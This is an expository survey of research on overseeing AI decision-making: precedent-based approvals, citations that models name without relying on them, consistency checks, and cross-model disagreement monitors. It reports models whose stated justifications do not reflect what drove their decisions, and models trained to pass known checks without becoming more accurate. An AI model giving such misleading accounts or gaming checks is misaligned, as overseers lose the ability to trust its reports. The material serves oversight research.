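Chen and Zhang assumed that the past decisions were correct. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when past decisions are incorrect. They gave language models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, then changed either the recorded outcomes or the facts of those cases. Each request they chose was a close call that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four attempts and denied in others.

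In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game on Steam, an online store, after an update removed a feature that the store had advertised. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The three past cases were near-copies of this request, altered so that the rules called for denial. In one of them, the customer had owned the game for 200 days. When all three cases were marked "deny", DeepSeek did not approve the request in any of six attempts. When the same cases were marked "approve", it approved the request all six times.

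To measure the effect of the facts, Yao and colleagues wrote three more near-copies of each request, changing the facts so that the rules called for approval. In these copies of the Steam request, the customers had played for less than two hours. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved 65 requests under the researchers' paraphrases of policies from nine real companies and agencies.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
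|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The effect of the recorded outcome is the difference between the top and bottom rows, averaged over the two columns:

$$\frac{(44.1 - 5.6) + (73.6 - 28.7)}{2} = 41.7 \text{ points}$$

The effect of the facts is the difference between the columns when no outcome is shown, 33.1 − 59.2, or about −26 points. Recorded approvals therefore made DeepSeek approve more often, but facts that supported approval had the opposite effect. It approved 55.1% of the requests without any past cases and 44.1% when given three near-copies with correctly recorded approvals.

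A possible reason is that a request made after three hours of play looks worse beside those of three customers who played for less than two. Lower approval would be reasonable if the comparison exposed a real weakness in the request. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies. The facts lowered approval by about 25 points for requests these people would approve and 23 points for those they would deny, so the facts did not just correct mistaken approvals. The model may treat whatever the request lacks as decisive even if the rules do not, or strong cases may raise its standard for approval. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

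The effect of the recorded outcome depended on how close the precedents were. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the outcome fell from 43 points to 9, with a confidence interval that reached zero. The effect of the facts fell only from 29 points to 22, which could be due to chance. This is a problem for overseers because the closest peers are the most useful for spotting inconsistent decisions, but their recorded outcomes also influence the model most.

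GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the public policies, with effects of 33 points for the outcome and −21 for the facts. On invented policies, recorded outcomes moved Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate by 31 points. Letting DeepSeek reason at length before answering reduced the effect of the outcome on the invented policies from 55 points to 38. The effect was only 4 points on a set of mostly clear-cut requests, but these were shown with another request's precedents, which have a weaker effect.

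### When the archive contains mistakes

Yao and colleagues also built an archive of 468 past cases and reversed the recorded outcomes of a quarter of them. DeepSeek then decided 34 close calls, using for each the three cases that a keyword search ranked highest. The table shows the net shift of its decisions toward the wrong outcomes, compared with those it made with a correct archive.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors in the highest-ranked cases |
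|---|---|---|
| Past cases with stored outcomes | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each outcome again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Past cases without outcomes | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Past cases with outcomes re-decided by a model | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

When DeepSeek sees no past cases, it also loses the influence of the correct outcomes, so the bottom row is not zero and the wrong outcomes account for only part of the change in the top row. Even so, a few errors in the cases the search retrieves most readily can do more damage than the same number scattered through the archive. Telling the model to rethink those cases hardly helped.

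Re-deciding each past case from its facts worked better, but the model doing this makes mistakes too. Even when the archive was correct, re-deciding led to different decisions on 22% to 30% of the close calls, compared with 15% when DeepSeek decided again with the stored outcomes. On the measure that Yao and colleagues had chosen in advance, which counts these new mistakes, re-deciding removed an estimated 31% to 50% of the shift, short of their goal of 70%.

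An archive with random errors still helped on easier cases. On 44 cases that the rules clearly settled, DeepSeek was right 94.7% of the time with that archive and 89.4% of the time without any past cases.

### Citing an authority without depending on it

In the Steam example, one of DeepSeek's explanations for approving the refund mentioned "similar past cases". This was accurate, since changing those cases' outcomes had changed the decision. But an overseer can't assume that a cited authority always affected the decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested this with seven openly available models, all much smaller than the leading ones.

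Researchers gave each model the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Then they asked about the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture. Similar tests covered the subject matter of US Supreme Court cases and obligations in confidentiality agreements. The researchers asked the models to name the authority they relied on, and the models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of answers.

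The verdict changed much less reliably. An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither, so the most informative cases are those where the right answer differs between the two questions. In these cases, depending on the model, the verdict changed 21% to 53% of the time for human rights, 33% to 67% for the Supreme Court and 50% to 67% for contracts.

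Ordinary mistakes could explain the higher figures. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, its verdict will change in 68% of these cases, because it will be right twice in 64% and wrong twice in 4%. But a model that answered at random would change its verdict half the time, so a model that changed its verdict in only 21% of cases was mostly giving the same answer whichever article it cited. The samples were small, with about 30 cases per model and only 10 to 12 for contracts.

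In another test, the models read an excerpt from a US court decision and chose which of five statements described the ruling in an earlier case. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice 0% to 22% of the time. This is weaker evidence that they ignored the precedent, because the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to choose correctly.

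An overseer can still use a citation to look up the precedent and judge whether it supports the outcome. To find out whether the decision depended on the precedent, the overseer would have to remove it or reverse its recorded outcome, then run the model again. In Chen and Zhang's method, a program calculates the decision from the precedents the model marked as relevant, so the overseer would only need to recount them without the disputed one. The recount would not show why the model marked those precedents as relevant.

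### What past cases leave undecided

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the problem of getting AI models to follow human values with the problem of guiding judges. Legal philosophers have long argued about how much past cases can guide them. H.L.A. Hart gives the example of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The son can't tell from watching alone which parts of the action to copy.

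Moderation precedents also don't always show why a decision was made. Suppose moderators removed a comment inviting people to join a chat server for a video game. They may have objected to the advertising, the outside link or the subject. A new comment linking to free medical advice has only the outside link in common with the first, so the precedent applies only if the moderators objected to the link. Adding more cases narrows the possible reasons, but any two cases still resemble each other in countless ways.

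Caputo describes three answers to this problem. Hart thought that when rules and precedents do not settle a case, judges have to weigh competing interests and choose. Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to find the interpretations that fit the important precedents, then select the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein prefers to reason from particular cases and narrow principles, because people can often agree on an outcome without agreeing on the deeper reason. For example, they may agree that an online service should treat children differently from adults but disagree about why. Sunstein concedes that analogies need a standard for deciding which similarities matter, and that the cases themselves cannot supply it.

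These disagreements affect how developers might use cases to train AI. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains models on written principles, but a principle such as "be fair" leaves much of its interpretation to the model. Researchers at the University of Washington, including Chen and Zhang, have proposed collecting cases instead. Experts identify features that matter, such as a user's age. A language model then writes cases that vary these features, and members of the public judge how an AI should respond.

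Caputo, who now works with these researchers, objects that the experts' choice of features excludes other people's views of what matters. He proposes that members of the public choose principles and then decide cases that test them. If people who chose different principles agreed on a case, the model would treat that decision as settled and reason from it. This proposal is untested, but some evidence supports combining rules with cases. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that training models on past cases as well as written safety rules made them safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

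### How a mistake becomes a precedent

Following precedent makes decisions more predictable but can entrench a mistake. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a mistake became entrenched on Facebook. The Board reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, and can overturn them.

During protests over a police killing in September 2020, a Colombian user posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. A human reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank of content linked to criminal organisations. Meta's software automatically removes images that match those in the bank, and in January 2022 it removed the user's post. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal and cited a different rule.

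Other people had posted the same cartoon, and 215 of them appealed when Meta removed it. Meta's reviewers decided 210 of those appeals in the users' favour. The appeals also set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Meta removed it from the bank only after the Board took up the case.

The bank is much simpler than legal precedent because it matches copies of an image, whereas courts apply precedent by analogy. But the successful appeals show the difference between reversing a decision and overruling the precedent behind it. Each appeal restored one post, while the entry that had caused the removal could go on removing others.

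### What overruling would require

Courts and legislatures can change a line of precedent. Caputo notes that Congress can pass a law to reverse a court's interpretation. A court can also replace its own test. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to restrict speech that posed a "clear and present danger", but in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) it replaced this test with one of "imminent lawless action". Judges disagree about when such changes are justified. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command", while the dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning the principle.

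*LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, explains that lawyers must check that a case is still "good law" before relying on it. An automated system needs a similar check, because a search for similar text will retrieve an overruled case as readily as a valid one. Someone must have the authority to withdraw a precedent, and the system must then stop using it immediately.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes two measures that come close to overruling a past decision. One is an "appeals circuit breaker", which some Meta teams were already using. When a small number of appeals succeed, and successes are frequent enough relative to failures, it suspends a group of entries so that reviewers can check them again. The other is an "ignore" bank for harmless images. Moving an image there is closer to overruling than deleting it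 is, because the move also protects future copies from removal.

Withdrawing the precedent does not correct the decisions already based on it. Meta reversed the remaining removals of the cartoon and the penalties users had received. To do the same, a system that reasons from similar cases would need a record of which precedents determined each decision, which Chen and Zhang's method produces. If a developer has instead trained a model on the cases, the developer has no single entry to withdraw and may need to train the model further to correct it.

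Correcting a bad precedent is harder if the system adds its own decisions to the archive. Suppose it follows one bad precedent and wrongly removes a comment, then relies on that removal to wrongly remove three more. Deleting the original precedent would leave four wrong removals in the archive, and they could outweigh a correct decision. The overseer would have to trace and reconsider all four. If a model re-decided every precedent before each use, as Yao and colleagues tried, this tracing would be unnecessary. But the archive would then reflect the model's current opinions, so the overseer could no longer use it as an independent check on the model.

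Appeals, like the Apple Card complaints, reveal only some mistakes, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. An overseer therefore has to check a sample of uncontested decisions. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish how often its banks wrongly included harmless content, for each policy. Meta declined to publish the figures in that form, arguing that figures for individual banks could be confusing without more context.

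## Consistency checks where no right answer is known

Moderators can correct a wrong decision by comparing the post with the rules, but some AI outputs allow no such check. Nobody can tell today whether a forecast for 2040 is right, and no human plays chess well enough to correct the best programs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed catching some errors in such outputs by looking for outputs that cannot all be right.

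In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Before the tournament, nobody can know whether that is a good forecast. But a team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model gives only 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

The general rule has two parts. $P$ is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, and $Q$ is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. A model $f$ is consistent if its outputs satisfy $Q$ whenever the inputs satisfy $P$. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, this means

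$$\text{if } P(a, b), \text{ then } Q\bigl(f(a), f(b)\bigr)$$

In the World Cup example, $P$ is the fact that a team must survive the group stage to win, and $Q$ requires the probability of surviving the group stage to be at least as high as the probability of winning. The true answers always satisfy $Q$, so if two outputs violate it, at least one of them is wrong. The violation does not show which one, and both may be wrong.

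The a fortiori constraint has the same form, but the COMPAS audit applied it to real defendants, who might differ in ways the public data did not record. Fluri and colleagues usually construct the second case themselves, so they can control what differs.

Software engineers have used this idea since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that an ordinary test needs an "oracle", something that determines whether an output is correct. Without one, a tester can still check how outputs relate to each other. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 3 and −3. One such relation can generate millions of tests without anyone having to work out a correct answer. But a broken program that returns 7 for every number would pass all of them.

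### Chess positions that should score the same

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, which scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, in which rotating or reflecting the board cannot affect the result. For three other checks, they used 400,000 positions from a database of games.

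| What changed | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| The only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| The two sides' positions swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences are small, but about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) show a serious contradiction. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

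When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a score, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that gradually altered positions to make the scores disagree found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

Later work on Stockfish, another leading chess program, was less favourable to the method. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study that had found deviations on every relation it tested. They concluded that the technique was not yet effective for finding Stockfish's faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program became much more consistent when the replication used deeper searches and positions from real games. Many of the original contradictions therefore came from asking for a quick estimate, so an overseer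 should run such checks with the settings the system uses in practice.

Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 500 pairs of rotated positions, and no model gave both positions scores within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. Some failures were refusals, because the models often declared a legal rotated position illegal.

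### Early results on forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasting. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
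| A quantity that can only rise (or only fall) does so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule, monotonicity, covers questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, or what the men's 100-metre record will be. Each model forecast 50 such quantities for each of five years between 2025 and 2040. The measure compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the years. Forecasts with only two neighbouring years swapped would score 0.05, so the failures in the table are more disordered than that.

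Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects from the Broward County data. They made ten variants of each suspect's record by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. Either decision could be the wrong one, so the contradiction doesn't show that the real suspect deserved bail.

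In another legal test, a smaller model predicted whether a state had violated someone's human rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model was already close to undecided. Fluri and colleagues then used a form of feature attribution, based on the model's internal weights, to find the fact most important to its prediction. When they reworded that fact and compared the predictions, the fault became visible, as half of the "no violation" predictions had flipped.

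### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

An overseer would like to use consistency as a sign of accuracy, especially for forecasts that nobody can check for years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works. It used ten consistency rules and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from the inconsistent forecasts.

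Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. At fixed prices, a bettor could sell a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1, whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues assume a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, which reduces the guaranteed profit to about one cent. For an event $x$ and its opposite $\neg x$, with forecasts $F(x)$ and $F(\neg x)$, the profit is

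$$-2\log\Bigl(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))}+\sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\Bigr)$$

This measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they yield nearly six cents.

The researchers compared these violations with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Across all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. Error rates on a general knowledge test predicted Brier scores less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

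The correlation between consistency and accuracy depended heavily on the rule. A rule about conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. For the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. These results compare a few forecasters with one another, so they do not show that an inconsistent answer from a particular model is more likely to be wrong.

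Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested that on seven recent models. In one question, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the records it receives. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

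$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked each model for these probabilities separately, then compared its direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller models had larger gaps, equivalent to about 6.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9 for Claude Haiku 5.5 at probabilities near 50%.

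Within every model, direct answers with a large gap had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the error of those with a small gap. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning, since an overseer can calculate it without knowing the truth.

The gap does not show which answer to trust. When the answers clearly conflicted, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

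Most of the recent models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* did very well on checks of two simple rules about the possible outcomes of an event. Contradictions are more common when a system answers related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it separately for the probabilities of events and their opposites. Each pair of probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points.

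### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested decisions about consumers for consistency, on the rule that two complaints with the same facts should receive the same remedy, however they are written. Priest took 1,000 complaints about American financial companies from a public database, after exploratory work on 2,000 others. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two age groups, three types of area, two levels of education and three levels of social status.

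Three AI systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and a payment. Two were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, older and smaller models from OpenAI. Each judged its own rewrites. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy instead of writing text. Priest converted these probabilities into decisions by setting a cut-off at which Jev awarded payment as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

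| System | Two versions of a complaint differ on whether to pay | Complaints with any disagreement among the 36 versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The right-hand figures are higher because a single version that differs from the rest is enough to count, even though it produces disagreement in only 35 of the 630 possible pairs.

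The systems favoured the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people, but the differences in how often they paid were all below half a percentage point. An audit of group averages alone would have missed most of the instability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Situation testing, which compares refusal rates between groups of similar people, could miss it for the same reason.

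Style probably didn't cause all of the disagreement. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again on a later day, it chose the same remedy 97.2% of the time, so its answer sometimes changed without any rewriting. The 97.2% covers all three remedies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.8%.

The systems did respond to the facts in the complaints. Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 of them to add a documented bank error or recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. These changes affected the remedy 49 to 387 times as much as the largest difference between styles.

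The most important check was whether the rewrites had kept the facts. Two models that had made none of the decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared all 36 versions of 40 complaints with the originals. They also examined 100 texts with deliberate changes to the facts and caught at least 98% of them. Among the ordinary rewrites, Claude flagged 3.3% as changing a fact that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. The two models rarely flagged the same rewrites, so the true rate is uncertain.

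Priest then removed every rewrite that either reviewing model had flagged or that contained a different dollar amount. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so changed facts probably explain little of its disagreement. The estimate for Jev was similar but much less precise, and changed facts could explain a substantial part of its disagreement. No person checked the rewrites, and both reviewing models could have missed the same subtle changes.

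### When passing means little

A system can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes three of their ten rules, including the one about opposites. A system can also give the same answer each time but justify it differently. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) repeatedly asked language models whether texts followed a set of instructions. The models' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But on tasks such as checking a word limit, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of the runs, because the models gave different counts.

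Training a system to pass known checks makes passing them less informative. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to fit a chosen rule. It became more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably improve on the others or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues saw something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the rule about opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions.

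In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a small model to give equally informative answers to differently worded prompts. This training rewards informative and stable answers without checking whether the advice is good. An overseer therefore needs some checks that the developer has not trained on. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another AI keep inventing new checks.

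### When a violation is a false alarm

A consistency rule may have exceptions. Mirroring a chess position from left to right preserves its value only if neither player can still castle, because the king ends up on a square from which castling is illegal. The 100-metre record can get slower if officials annul a time because of doping. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a forecast can change the event it predicts. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail might cause customers to withdraw their money.

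Even when the rule is sound, the altered input may not meet its conditions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three language models, in which the outputs broke the expected relation 18% of the time. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a flawed change to the input, such as a paraphrase that altered the meaning.

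People can also disagree about what counts as relevant. Priest treats tone as irrelevant to the remedy, but notes that distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, which some regulators expect companies to recognise. Prabhune and colleagues want a company's policies to stay the same for everyone who asks about them, but accept that medical advice should depend on age or pregnancy.

### Showing the contradiction to an overseer

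Suppose a bank's AI recommends a refund for a formally worded complaint about a duplicate fee, but nothing for a casual version of the same complaint. A useful display would put the two texts side by side, mark the differences, and show both outcomes and the rule they break. This is a contrastive explanation in which the foil is the AI's own answer to another version. It also avoids the privacy problem of using real peer cases. The display should include how often the AI breaks the rule, because one striking pair could make a generally reliable system look useless. Leela, for example, still beats every human at chess despite its terrible blunder with the rook.

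The overseer should first check that both versions contain the same facts, then run each several times. If the answers to a single text vary, a difference between the versions may not be due to their wording. In Potash's results, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly appeared or disappeared depending on how the question was phrased, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's largely persisted across phrasings.

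Deciding which answer to believe is harder. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Averaging would change both forecasts to 45%. This improves both if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

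Examining the reasons behind the conflicting answers seems to work better. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on each group of related questions and revise the forecasts. This reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when the model did not see the reasoning. Another language model, without this training, removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. A human overseer could similarly compare the evidence behind both answers instead of choosing a number between them. None of these studies tested whether people who do this make better decisions.

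In the refund case, the overseer can decide without the AI by checking the customer's original letter and the account records. A bank could also give the AI every complaint written in two styles and send the complaint to a person if the answers differ. At GPT-5-mini's rate, a person would review about 6% of complaints. This check would miss cases where both versions get the same wrong answer.

Correcting the system is harder. Terragni notes that a failed test of ordinary software usually points to a particular piece of code, whereas a language model's fault may lie among billions of numbers. Developers can change the instructions, filter the outputs or retrain the model, then repeat the checks.

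Priest tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the AI judged it. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps by about 90%. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and Jev then favoured the younger and less educated styles. Rewriting did not make individual decisions detectably more stable for either system, so a customer's refund could still depend on the wording of the complaint.

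## Other AI models as the comparison

Consistency checks compare how one model answers different inputs. An overseer can also give the same case to different models. If their answers conflict, a difference between cases cannot be the reason.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second language model to flag answers that are probably wrong when the correct answer isn't available. It mainly targets confident errors. An unsure model spreads its probability over several possible answers, which a monitoring program can detect, but this signal is missing when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

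### Measuring a second model's surprise

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Writing an answer takes one run of the model, called a forward pass, for each new token, but a single forward pass over an existing answer gives the probabilities at every position.

In Gorbett and Jana's method, the first model answers a question. The second model then reads the question and the answer in one forward pass, without writing anything, and a program turns its probabilities into two measures. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is high when the second model gave low probabilities to the tokens that the first model wrote:

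$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $p_v$ is the second model's probability. Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how widely the second model spread its probability over all possible tokens $w$ at each position:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

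In one of their examples, the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the first model answers 1942 instead of 1941. With invented probabilities, and treating each year as one token, the measures for two possible second models would be:

| Second model's probabilities | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for 1941, and 1% each for 1942 and four other years | 100 | 0.28 |
| 25% each for four years, including 1942 | 4 | 1.39 |

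The model in the top row gives nearly all of its probability to 1941 and very little to 1942, so CMP is high and CME is low. The model in the bottom row spreads its probability over more answers, so CME is higher. If the first model had correctly answered 1941, CMP in the top row would fall to about 1, but CME would stay the same.

### How well the measures flag wrong answers

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of small models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions with or without a text to consult, and GSM8K has multi-step arithmetic problems. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each figure is an average across the pairs in which the second model was more than 5 percentage points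 more accurate than the first.

| Questions | First model's own uncertainty | CMP | CME | Whether the two models' answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA with a text | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA without a text | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

CMP clearly improved on the first model's own uncertainty only on MMLU. On the trivia questions, that uncertainty was already a fairly good warning. On arithmetic, both measures were weak, perhaps because the second model read the faulty working before the wrong result, which made the result less surprising.

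Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers worked better on every task, and far better on arithmetic. This takes more compute because the second model has to produce a full solution, but that may be justified for a decision about someone's loan. The measures that need less compute make more sense for screening millions of routine answers.

Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct barely beat guessing, with scores between 0.51 and 0.60. Larger models may well do better.

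The measures fail when the second model lacks the same knowledge as the first. Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were almost equally accurate on trivia questions that came with a text (64% and 65%). When Qwen read Mistral's answers, CMP scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. CMP can also penalise a correct answer because the second model would have worded it differently.

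A second model doesn't have to be much better than the first to be useful. On MMLU, the size of its advantage made no clear difference, and the best result (0.90) came from two models of equal size from different developers. On TriviaQA, CMP worked better when the second model knew more. But Gorbett and Jana never used a second model that was less accurate than the first, and anyone overseeing the most capable model available would have to use one.

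### Why agreement is weaker evidence

When a question has one right answer, two models that disagree can't both be right, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. In one pair that Gorbett and Jana tested on MMLU, the average CMP was nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both were wrong. CMP's warning depended on the second model not making the same error.

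How much agreement is worth therefore depends on how often the models fail together. Simply counting how often they match is misleading, because two accurate models will usually both be right. Error consistency, written $\kappa$ (kappa), corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which the models are both right or both wrong. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance if their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their errors are independent. By chance, two models that are each 80% accurate would both be right in 64% of cases and both be wrong in 4%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90, $\kappa$ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A $\kappa$ of 0 means their errors coincide as often as chance predicts, and 1 means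 they always fail on the same cases.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors ($\kappa$ = 0) | Shared errors ($\kappa$ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 5 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |

Suppose each question has four options. With independent errors, the models would pick the same wrong option in about a third of the 4 cases where both fail, so an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. With shared errors, if they pick the same wrong option in 60% of the 15 cases where both fail, an agreed answer would be right 89% of the time, not much better than a single model's 80%. An overseer who reviewed only the disagreements would find about 19 of the first model's 20 errors if errors were independent, but only 11 if they were shared.

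### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

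Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An overseer may therefore think two models are independent when they aren't.

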